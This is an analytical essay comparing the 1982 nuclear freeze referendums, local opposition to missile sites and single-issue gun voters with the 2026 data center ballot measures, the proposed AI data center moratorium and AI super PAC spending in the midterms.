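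Direct evidence that sponsors were responding to voters is limited. A month after the election, Trahan argued in an article for the news site Transformer that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver the safeguards voters were asking for. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argued in the same series that if Republicans wanted to win in 2028, they should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Moran was not listed as a backer of any of the three bills.

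Both politicians were looking ahead to the next election. Electoral leverage often works this way. In the spring of 1982, Reagan's staff were already worrying about the 1984 vote. But the White House feared a specific movement with a specific demand, while Moran's advice would let Republicans satisfy worried voters with much weaker rules than those in the SAFE AI Act.

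## When voters decide one question or one site at a time

A majority that ranks an issue low can fail to elect candidates who share its view and still win when the issue appears by itself on the ballot. On November 2, 1982, California voters approved a measure calling for a nuclear freeze but elected Pete Wilson, who opposed the freeze, to the Senate over Jerry Brown, who had advertised his support for it.

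Besley and Coate (2008), in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, identify three reasons why competition between candidates may leave policy on a particular issue out of line with what most citizens want. All three depend on citizens having only one vote to cast for a person who will decide many issues, such as taxes and crime. Citizens who can put a law directly on the ballot can vote on one issue separately, or "unbundle" it from the rest.

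In a hypothetical Senate race, Smith opposes the nuclear freeze and Jones supports it. Every voter gives the economy a weight of 0.9 and the freeze a weight of 0.1, and votes for whichever candidate seems better on the economy.

| Share of voters | Better on the economy | View of the freeze | Vote for senator | Vote on a freeze measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | Smith | for | Smith | yes |
| 17% | Smith | against | Smith | no |
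| 32% | Jones | for | Jones | yes |
| 13% | Jones | against | Jones | no |

Smith wins by 55 percent to 45, and the freeze measure passes by 70 to 30. Smith would lose the seat over the freeze only if more than 13 percent of Smith's pro-freeze voters switched to Jones. Until that looks likely, Smith can keep opposing the freeze even though 70 percent of voters support it.

Sometimes neither candidate shares the voters' view on a less important issue. In the model in the technical appendix to *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, the majority group in each party chooses the candidate and prefers someone who shares its views. If the two groups agree on the less important issue, both candidates will take the same side, whatever the wider public thinks.

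The measure in the example would pass by 70 to 30 even if voters gave the freeze a weight of 0.001, because each yes counts once no matter how much the voter cares. A landslide on a ballot measure is therefore good evidence of which side people take but very poor evidence of salience. The result changes policy only if the government holding the vote controls the matter, as a town does when it refuses to rezone a field and a state does not when it votes to halt missile production.

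### The freeze referendums of 1982

Wisconsin voted first. In September, its voters approved an advisory question that the legislature had put on the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question*. Nine more states voted on November 2. The District of Columbia, Philadelphia and Dade County, which includes Miami, also voted that day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze*.

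Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a pair of documents for history students, gives the year's total as ten states and 37 cities and counties, which together had 30 percent of American voters. On Election Day alone, the freeze won in 38 of 39 places, according to an Associated Press count in the Orlando Sentinel's *Arms-limit issues win in 38 areas*.

Support varied between states. New Jersey's measure, which also recommended spending the savings on tax cuts and human services, won 66.0 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1*, and carried every county. Oregon's won 61.5 percent and was the only statewide measure to pass there that day, according to Matassa (1982) in *Oregon awaits the freeze*. Rhode Island's won 58.7 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Rhode Island Freeze on Production and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*.

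California's Proposition 12 had the closest of these results. It passed with 52.3 percent, a lead of about 343,000 out of 7.4 million votes, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 12*. Reagan had been the state's governor, and his administration campaigned against the measure. The freeze did much better in national polls. The White House may have persuaded many Californians, but poll respondents usually answer before hearing the opposing arguments, and support for a measure often falls during a campaign.

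Arizona was the only state to reject the freeze. The Christian Science Monitor took the result as agreement with Reagan that a freeze would lock the country into inferiority. Arizona was conservative, but voters approved the freeze in Montana and North Dakota, which were also conservative and housed many of the Air Force's missiles. The Arizona measure would also have declared the last Sunday in May "Peace Sunday", according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201*. Some voters who supported a freeze may have opposed the measure because of the holiday, which would be a small case of bundling.

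Voters that day rejected handgun control in California and a nickel deposit on bottles and cans in four western states, so they were not simply approving liberal causes. Those proposals would have cost some people money or restricted what they could buy, while a vote for the freeze did neither.

The freeze measures changed no weapons program, because they required at most a letter from a governor to officials in Washington. But they showed many members of Congress how their own constituents had voted, which was harder to dismiss than a national poll. That probably contributed to the House's vote against the MX missile in December, but dozens of members supported both the freeze and the missile the following May. Members knew from the referendums which side their voters took on the freeze, but not whether any of them would vote against a member over a missile.

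### The data center measures of 2026

Opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local contests on November 3, 2026, according to Ballotpedia's count in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support for data centers. The approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums.

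Lundry, who ran a separate tracker, counted 47 measures that day and 46 wins for restriction. Ballotpedia's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reported the same totals, but for the whole year up to mid-November. Lundry and Ballotpedia evidently disagreed about which measures were about data centers.

Most contests were not close. In Lundry's count, the side favoring restriction won 73 percent of all votes, and its median result was about 77 percent. Its share depended on the question on the ballot.

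| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about procedure that does not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required some developers seeking tax breaks to post a bond, and it won 87 percent of the vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn four rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. But Sprigg Township, also in Ohio, adopted zoning with only 53 percent. Zoning was the township's only way to gain a say over a data center planned at an old power plant, but it also meant accepting new rules on land in general.

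The one restrictive measure that voters rejected, in Harwood, North Dakota, was also about procedure. It would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large developments, and residents voted against it 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center already approved there, and that the mayor disputed that the result was a referendum on data centers.

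Clarksville, Arkansas, is a better counterexample. On December 1 its voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The vote was on financing, not directly on whether to build, but opponents had gathered signatures to force it and lost. Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, were also due to vote later in December.

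Places that vote on data centers are not typical of the country. Of 38 measures on Ballotpedia's list in September, 31 had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions (Byrne 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). Residents there cared enough to collect signatures, often in response to a developer's plans. This selection probably did not inflate the results much, since national polls find similar opposition.

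Mills reported that Persily, the Stanford law professor, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted. Ballot measures suit an issue like this. In Ohio, a Republican who disliked data centers could vote against them without helping a Democrat.

The 2026 measures had more legal force than the freeze referendums, but far fewer people voted on them. Only nine of the 38 on the September list were advisory. The 47 measures in Lundry's count drew about 260,000 votes in total, while Proposition 12 drew about 28 times as many in California alone. A member of Congress from Boston or Phoenix learned little about local opinion from the 2026 measures, and none of them was about dangerous AI.

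### Missiles near people's homes

Local opposition to weapons sites twice forced the US government to change its nuclear plans, with different results for arms control.

In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of interceptor missiles intended mainly to protect American cities from a small Chinese attack. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and the Army planned to put some of them in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities. In late 1968 and early 1969, residents packed public meetings to object to having the warheads near their homes. Scientists who lived nearby explained to them how an accident might happen, and also argued that the system would work poorly and speed up the arms race.

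The new Nixon administration suspended Sentinel in February 1969. A month later it announced a revised system, Safeguard, which would mostly protect missile silos in thinly populated areas. Moving the interceptors dealt with the suburbs' main complaint, but by then senators were questioning the whole program. An amendment to stop Safeguard failed that August when the Senate split 50 to 50. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each country to two antimissile sites, later reduced to one. The United States completed only one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and closed it in 1976.

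Arms control advanced in this case, and the protests probably helped by drawing the Senate's attention to a program it had previously accepted. But the Soviets also had to want limits, and Nixon's officials argued that building Safeguard gave the United States something to trade in negotiations.

The MX dispute began with a plan that President Carter approved in 1979. The Air Force would move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada, so that Soviet planners could not tell which shelters to attack. Ranchers feared for their land and water, and Western Shoshone people and environmental groups also objected. In May 1981 the leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, to which most people in Utah belonged, publicly opposed the plan. Their statement also deplored the arms race.

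Reagan cancelled the shelters that October but kept the missile. He said the Soviets could build enough warheads to overwhelm the shelters. Both states had voted for him by wide margins, and Nevada's senator Paul Laxalt was a close friend, so local opposition very likely mattered too. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles into existing silos in Wyoming.

The gain for arms control was much less clear here. Without the shelters, the administration had no convincing place to put the MX, which helped critics in Congress cut the number of missiles. But the remaining missiles stood in fixed silos whose locations the Soviets knew. Each carried ten warheads, which made it a tempting target for a first strike and gave American commanders a reason to launch early in a crisis. People in Utah and Nevada avoided having the missiles nearby, but each one the country kept was arguably more dangerous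 than it would have been in the shelters.

In both disputes, the government could satisfy nearby residents by putting the weapons somewhere else. Limits on the weapons depended on scientists and members of Congress who opposed the weapons at any site.

### What data center opponents want

There is little direct evidence on how many opponents of data centers also want rules on dangerous AI, but many must hold both views because both are common. Gallup found that 71 percent opposed local data centers, and AP-NORC found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. If both figures applied to the same group of people, at least 35 percent would hold both views, and about 45 percent would if the two opinions were unrelated.

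Local opponents of data centers mostly cite effects on their own communities. In Desjardins and Anderson's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, the Washington Post reporter Clara Ence Morse ranked environmental concerns first, including water, pollution and land use, and also named energy prices. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers. A state could address all of these complaints without changing how anyone develops AI.

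But a person may object to a data center because it is the only part of AI that a town can vote on. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) suggests that opposing data centers may feel to some people like their only tangible way to register concern or anger about AI. Buchanan's focus groups partly support this idea. When he told participants that data centers power services such as GPS and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more. They doubted that AI was worth having, which is a broader objection than noise but falls short of fearing a catastrophe.

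People who work on AI risk disagree about whether to join forces with these opponents. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that everyday grievances may be what gets extinction risk onto the political agenda. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says there that people who talk about present problems may still believe in Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between communities protesting data centers and researchers writing about superintelligence. It contrasts them with climate activists, who disagree about much but share the goal of slowing global warming.

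Some critics of AI companies, including Schneier and Sanders (2026) in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, fear that the local fights over data centers distract people from the companies' growing power over the economy and politics. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the Vermont senator.) Mamo, the Democratic adviser, told Newsweek's audience that parts of the country want the economic development, and that banning construction nationwide would be a mistake.

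The antimissile protests partly support the more hopeful view. Suburban residents in 1969 did not need to be experts on deterrence, because the scientists who helped them had already connected the local missile site to nuclear strategy. Many data center opponents are organized enough to hear a similar argument. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026) quotes an estimate that at least 430 Facebook groups, with more than 525,000 members, oppose data centers. It is unknown how many of those members care about AI itself.

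### Whether a blocked site slows AI

A company that loses one site will usually turn to its next choice. The loss slows AI only if the next site is much more expensive or takes longer to connect to power, or if the company has no other site to use. A single town's ban rarely has that effect, because the company can look in the next county.

The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. People in Memphis still shared air and water with the site but no longer had a say in the decision. The institute uses the case to argue that local bans are not enough and that a national moratorium is needed.

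Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* is skeptical of moratoriums and does not expect them to slow construction nationally, though at least 100 localities have approved pauses and at least 15 states have considered them. Schneier on Security argues that AI companies can win the fights that matter most to them and tolerate losing a significant fraction of their proposals. American companies were spending about $750 billion on data centers in 2026.

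Only six of the November measures that Lundry counted concerned specific projects, while the Washington Examiner article cites an estimate of more than 1,500 data centers in development. This comparison understates the effect of bans, because they also discourage future proposals. If large states banned new data centers at the same time, companies might run short of good alternatives within the United States. Local votes could help bring about such bans by persuading governors, as the freeze referendums helped persuade members of Congress.

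### A moratorium tied to AI safety

The most direct attempt to join the two causes is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced on March 25. The bill opens with warnings about AI from executives and scientists, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will "wipe us out". It would then stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that:

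- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they do not threaten people's well-being, their rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent job losses;
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only where the affected communities can approve or reject them.

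Congress would also have to end the moratorium expressly. In theory, this would turn anger about electricity bills into pressure for AI safety, because companies that wanted to build would have a reason to support a law requiring federal approval of their models. But a later Congress could lift the moratorium in exchange for any law it liked. If voters mostly cared about their bills, legislators could protect them from higher bills without requiring federal approval of AI products.

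Unlike local bans, the bill guards against relocation abroad by banning exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) warns that a moratorium would send investment to India and the Nordic countries. The export ban would block much of that movement if the government could enforce it, because American companies design most leading AI chips.

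Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* objects to the export ban because many of its conditions have nothing to do with AI safety, so a friendly country could lose access to chips over its labor or environmental laws. It also argues that a moratorium would not stop AI development, and that the United States would lose the leverage it gets from having data centers on its own territory. The free-market Cato Institute opposes a federal moratorium partly because it considers data center siting a local matter.

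Some people who share Sanders's fears also oppose the bill. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* quotes his warning that humans could lose control of the planet and agrees that the concern is very serious. But it argues that a temporary moratorium is unlikely to slow AI meaningfully and could hurt AI safety by association. The freeze gives this worry some support, since voters already linked the Democrats' arms control policies with weakness on defense.

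Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. Her statement in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) mentioned the "existential harm" of AI, along with surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills. The Associated Press had already judged the proposal unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026).

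Two weeks after the midterms, members of Congress and newly elected Democrats urged passage of a national moratorium at a press conference hosted by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Representative Jim McGovern accusing the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices, the power grid, air and water.

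Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also called for a moratorium after his party's losses. He is one of the few politicians who have pursued both issues, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). In February he cosponsored a bill to make data centers supply their own power. After a July incident involving OpenAI's AI agents, he opened an investigation and asked experts who is liable "when AI goes rogue". Matt Hasan, an economist whom Newsweek interviewed, cautioned that a coalition demanding accountability from AI companies is not the same as one prepared to halt construction nationally.

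Before the election, the House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would force state regulators to consider making data centers absorb the cost of the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Such a law could address the local grievance by lowering families' power bills, but it would put no limits on the AI systems inside the data centers.

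## When a committed minority outweighs an indifferent majority

In April 2013 the US Senate rejected a plan to require background checks for more gun purchases. Four months earlier a gunman had murdered 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. About 90 percent of Americans supported wider checks. The plan failed partly because Senate rules required 60 votes and it received 54, but more than 40 senators voted against something that most people in their own states presumably wanted.

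In 2017, gun control ranked about as low among Americans' concerns as AI does now. In Gallup's surveys that year, less than 2 percent named it as the country's most important problem, less than 3 percent named the environment, and less than half a percent named abortion (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019, *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*). Politicians are still cautious on such issues. Economists' explanation is that if a small group votes on an issue and everyone else votes on other issues, an officeholder gains by siding with the small group.

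### Governors who could not run again

Besley and Coate stressed that citizens have only one vote to cast on many issues, so they can't punish a politician over a minor one. List and Sturm (2006), in *How Elections Matter*, argue that this overlooks people who vote on that issue alone.

Their model has four kinds of voters. Left-wing and right-wing voters care only about public spending, while "green" and "brown" voters care only about whether the government adopts an environmental policy. Everyone knows where each party stands on spending, but a governor's own opinion of the environmental policy is private. Governors can serve two terms. A first-term governor who dislikes the policy will adopt it anyway if:

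increase in the chance of re-election × value of another term > cost of acting against one's own views

The increase depends on how many more green voters there are than brown ones, and on how close the election is. Suppose 2 percent of voters are green, 0.5 percent are brown, and the rest do not care about the policy. A governor who adopts the policy wins the 2 percent and loses the 0.5 percent, so the governor's margin is 3 points better than if the governor had won the brown voters and lost the green ones. That could decide an even race but not one with a 30-point lead.

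In the second term, the governor cannot run again and has no reason to please either group. List and Sturm used this to test the model by comparing governors who could seek another term with those who legally could not, in 48 states from 1970 to 2000. They measured environmental policy by state spending on fish and game, forests and parks, and other natural resources, which averaged about $27 per person in early 1980s dollars.

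The study used 1987 membership in Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation to estimate how many green voters each state had. Membership ranged from 0.25 percent of the population in Mississippi to just over 2 percent in Vermont. The eight states with the highest membership were classed as green and the rest as brown.

| Type of state | Governor's last election | Change in spending when the governor could not run again |
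|---|---|---|
| Green | close | down about 20% |
| Green | about 65% of the vote | none |
| Brown | close | up about 9% |
| Brown | about 70% of the vote | none |

The changes are relative to average spending across all the states. They go in opposite directions, which is hard to reconcile with a general explanation such as governors becoming careless about money near the end of their careers.

The measures are rough, though. List and Sturm had no count of voters who opposed environmental policy, so they classed a state as "brown" if it had fewer members of green groups. Money for fish and game also pleases hunters, many of whom would not call themselves environmentalists. And Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Guns, Environment, and Abortion* that governors who win a second term may differ from those who lose, perhaps in political skill.

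### Senators near an election

The US Senate allows a comparison that avoids this last problem. Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of them face election every two years, so on any vote some are close to an election and others are years away. The same senator also votes on guns or pollution at different points in a term.

In the model that Bouton and colleagues test, each side's influence is its size multiplied by its intensity. Suppose 5 percent of voters oppose gun control with an intensity of 10, and 60 percent support it with an intensity of 0.5. The totals are 50 and 30, so a senator gains by voting with the 5 percent. Bouton and colleagues simplify this by setting the majority's intensity to zero. Voters also remember recent events better, so a senator who favors gun control can support it early in a term and oppose it in the last two years.

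They expected this switch only where the committed group was medium-sized, because the senator can ignore a tiny group throughout the term and has to obey a very large one from the first day.

The 2018 version covers 14 Senate votes on guns between 1994 and 2012, 397 on the environment between 1971 and 2012, and 51 on reproductive rights between 1997 and 2012. In the later version, Democrats in the last two years of their terms were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights than other Democrats. When Bouton and colleagues compared each senator's votes only with that senator's own votes at other times, the difference was about 10 points. Republicans, who mostly supported gun rights already, showed no such shift.

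On the environment, Republicans moved about 2 points toward the green side. Nobody moved on abortion, which has many committed voters on both sides. Senators who were retiring, or whose last margin of victory was in the top tenth, did not switch on guns or the environment. Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, voted for gun rights only once, in 2008, shortly before he faced reelection.

Fourteen votes is a small sample for drawing conclusions about guns. In the 2018 version, most comparisons between Democrats met only a loose standard of statistical significance, and the environmental result for individual senators was borderline. The effect is also modest. If the Senate has 50 Democrats and about 17 are near an election, a 10-point shift changes one or two votes. But this estimate counts only senators who switch, so it leaves out those who side with gun owners throughout their six-year terms because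 they never feel safe enough to do otherwise.

Campaign money, the obvious rival explanation, seems insufficient. Groups concerned with gun policy often win, yet they spent only about 2 percent as much on lobbying as the finance and insurance industry did. Even after accounting for campaign contributions, *Guns and Votes* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2013) finds that senators moved toward gun rights near elections.

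### Why support for gun permits did not become law

Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Attitude-action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control*, found that opponents of gun permits were much more likely than supporters to have acted on their views, although supporters felt slightly more strongly. People often assume that opponents of gun control win because they feel more strongly. The 1978 national survey behind the finding asked whether people favored a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun, how strongly they felt about it, and whether they had ever written to an official or given money over it.

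Opponents who felt strongly tended to write letters and give money, while strong feelings made little difference to what supporters did. Schuman and Presser suggest that opponents may have had better organizations, which could get people who felt strongly to write letters.

Schuman repeated the survey in 2011 and found the same pattern, as Contexts' *The Gun Control Paradox* describes. Fifty-seven percent supported permits and 43 percent opposed them. Supporters again reported stronger feelings. Opponents were only slightly more likely to say a candidate's position was important to their vote for Congress, according to Washington Monthly's *Howard Schuman asks*. But 13 percent of opponents had both written and given money, compared with 3 percent of supporters.

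Those percentages mean that about 5.6 percent of all respondents were highly active opponents and 1.7 percent were highly active supporters. A member of Congress who judged opinion by letters and donations would have thought opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one.

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun rights group, probably accounts for some of this. Among opponents, 34 percent of the most active were members, compared with 4 percent of the rest. We can't tell from the survey how much of the difference the NRA created, because people who already write letters about guns are also the most likely to join. Still, a poll question about strength of feeling would have misidentified which side was more committed. That is a reason for caution about the quarter of voters who called data centers "crucial" in 2026.

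### The freeze's election committees

Fiske found that 77 percent favored a nuclear freeze but that most of them, much like supporters of gun permits, did nothing about it. Several committees tried to turn those who were active into an electoral force.

The oldest was the Council for a Livable World, which the physicist Leo Szilard founded in 1962 to support arms control. An early appeal asked regular supporters to spend 2 percent of their income on its work, including contributions to candidates. The council concentrated the money on a few Senate races. One of its first candidates, George McGovern, won in South Dakota by a few hundred votes and became the state's first Democratic senator in 26 years. With a margin that small, the money could well have decided the race, but so could many other factors.

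Twenty years later, the Council for a Livable World targeted 18 Senate races, and its affiliate Peace PAC named a "Doomsday Dozen" of House members it wanted to defeat, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. The council says it has now helped elect more than 400 members of Congress, though that total presumably includes many candidates who would have won without its help.

The freeze campaign stayed out of elections until 1983. After the House passed a weak freeze resolution that May, activists set up a separate political action committee, Freeze Voter '84. At the campaign's national conference that year, more than 500 delegates committed to electing candidates who supported a freeze. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that they also decided to press Congress to cut funding for testing and deploying weapons instead of asking Reagan again to negotiate. A vote to cut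 funding would be harder to reconcile with support for new missiles than the May resolution had been.

*US, Canada to make peace an election issue* (Langille 1984) describes how Freeze Voter chose its races. It looked for close contests in which the candidates clearly disagreed about arms control and the district already had many freeze supporters. It also considered whether an incumbent sat on a committee that mattered for defense. These are nearly the conditions under which List and Sturm would expect a small group to have influence. Freeze Voter sent candidates trained organizers and volunteers instead of money. Teams of ten trained on a Saturday morning and then spent the day knocking on doors.

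By the election, Freeze Voter had raised nearly $3.5 million, more than the $2 million its national and state committees had planned for. The Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Freeze Voter Records* lists 20 full-time national staff, 20,000 volunteers, and 40 affiliated committees in 32 states. Freeze Voter was the 13th-largest committee in the country that did not belong to a company or a union.

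Freeze Voter was still small next to its opponents. Terry Dolan's National Conservative Political Action Committee raised $19.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *PACs Donated Record Sum in '84, FEC Says* (1985). The Christian Science Monitor reported that gun rights supporters spent $5 million in 1982 to defeat a single handgun measure in California. That was more than Freeze Voter raised nationwide in 1984.

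Some of the money that people gave out of fear of nuclear war was not spent on elections. Representative Edward Markey's U.S. Committee Against Nuclear War spent only 3 percent of its receipts on candidates in 1983 and 1984. In the next election cycle, it had raised $270,000 but given candidates $250 by the time Washington Monthly examined its accounts.

### Whether anyone lost a seat over the freeze

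Candidates supported by Freeze Voter won four of the eight Senate races it targeted in 1984 and 25 of the 35 House races, or about two thirds overall. This is less impressive than it would be if all the races had been even, because some of the candidates were incumbents, who usually win, such as Senator Carl Levin of Michigan and Representative Gerry Studds of Massachusetts. Before the election, some people had hoped that Freeze Voter could gain 12 House seats and perhaps end Republican control of the Senate, but Republicans gained seats in the House and kept the Senate.

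Three defeated Republicans are the most plausible candidates for having lost over the freeze:

- John Rousselot of California, whom a pro-freeze committee had targeted, lost his House seat in 1982. But the state had redrawn its districts, and he was running in a strongly Democratic one.
- Roger Jepsen of Iowa lost his Senate seat to Tom Harkin in 1984 by about 12 points. Iowa's farms were in crisis, and Jepsen had suffered a series of embarrassing stories about his personal conduct.
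- Charles Percy of Illinois lost to Paul Simon the same year by about 2 points. He chaired the committee that had rejected the freeze in 1982.

Percy's case is the best of the three, since a net switch of 1 percent of voters would have been enough to cost him the seat. But a donor who considered him hostile to Israel had spent more than $1 million against him, and many conservatives disliked him too. Any of these opponents could claim to have beaten him. The evidence does not show that any officeholder lost because of the freeze.

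Freeze Voter had a better claim to have saved an ally's seat. *Nuclear Freeze Activists Warm to Task Ahead* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reports that Representative George Brown, a California Democrat, credited his 1984 re-election to the group, whose volunteers had put up 1,000 yard signs for him. The newspaper's source was a Freeze Voter organizer who was raising money at the time. Even so, a politician who believes volunteers saved his seat has a strong reason to keep them happy, whether or not he is right.

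The 1982 election offers a rough measure of how much voting changed Congress. CBS News found that 55 percent of newly elected House members favored the freeze, compared with 49 percent of incumbents. There were about 80 new members, so the difference is about five people. Democrats gained 26 seats that year, mostly because of the recession, and that alone could explain the difference.

The freeze had committed voters on both sides. In the Republicans' 1984 survey, people who named defense as an important issue mostly voted for Reagan. In this respect, the freeze looks more like abortion than gun control in the work of Bouton and colleagues. A Republican senator who moved toward the freeze to win over one group risked offending the other.

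After 1984, Freeze Voter shrank to one full-time employee. It targeted five Senate races in 1986, and two of its candidates won. In 1987 its director acknowledged that the movement was losing momentum and that the number of peace groups asking for money confused the public. The board dissolved Freeze Voter in February 1989.

War ranked much higher on Gallup's question in April 1987, during this decline, than in 1982, when the movement was growing fastest. Many Americans were naming nuclear war as a top problem while the organization that was supposed to mobilize them as voters could barely pay its staff. Salience and organized commitment can rise and fall separately, and politicians have more to fear when both are high.

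### Two networks of AI super PACs

Supporters of light AI regulation raised money for the 2026 midterms before anyone had organized voters on the issue. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish critics in both parties. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* credits Fairshake with helping to elect more than 50 candidates. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it.

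| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws | stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | significant backing from Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million |
| Structure | one arm for each party | one arm for each party |
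| Spending on Alex Bores | more than $8.1 million against | about $15 million for |

The table draws on Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be used for elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. More than a quarter of that went to one House primary, so the average of a little over $1 million per seat is misleading.

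### The primary in New York's 12th District

New York's 12th Congressional District covers much of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary is almost certain to go to Congress. Its longtime representative, Jerrold Nadler, was retiring, and Alex Bores was one of the Democrats who ran to replace him. Bores, a state Assembly member, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for companies that develop the most powerful AI models.

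Leading the Future made Bores its first target and had paid for more than $1 million in negative advertising months before the June primary. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consulting firm Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the attacks might backfire by letting Bores present himself as a victim of "a small group of AI oligarchs". The spending against him eventually passed $8.1 million, and Public First spent nearly twice as much on his behalf.

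Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who had once worked for Nadler and who also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future could say that Bores, the author of an AI law, had lost after it opposed him, and other state legislators may well have noticed. But the group spent $8.1 million to defeat him, and the winner also supports AI safety. Public First's $15 million did not produce a victory either, though Bores might have done worse without it.

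A voter who cared only about AI safety could have chosen either Bores or Lasher, so we can't tell from the result how many such voters there were. The race had otherwise looked ideal for finding them, because fewer people vote in primaries, all the main candidates belonged to the same party, and one of them was known nationally for his work on AI risk. Lasher's decision to campaign on AI safety is more informative than the result, because he apparently saw something to gain from matching Bores, or something to lose from not doing so.

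### The South Carolina Senate race

The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by the end of October. By its calculation, just 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Much of the other general election money went to candidates who were almost certain to win.

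South Carolina was the main exception. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham against the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews, who attacked Graham over data centers, won. This was the industry's largest loss, and the most it spent on any competitive general election race. The $4.8 million is more than 5 percent of the networks' spending, so either much of it came in the last days or Sledge did not count the race as contested.

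The defeat shows that $4.8 million was not enough to save a Republican in a very bad year for Republicans. The industry's support may also have hurt Graham by confirming what Andrews said about her, but Republicans lost many close races that year with no AI money involved. In the closest races, most Republicans whom either network supported lost, including those on Public First's side, so voters were evidently not distinguishing between them by their position on AI regulation.

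Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

### What the money shows about voters

Super PAC spending is good evidence of how much a few donors care. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave Leading the Future $50 million, more than 14 times what Freeze Voter raised from its many supporters in 1984. Even adjusted for inflation, Public First spent more on the Bores primary than Freeze Voter had for the entire country. But Freeze Voter had 20,000 volunteers, who gave their time and would presumably vote.

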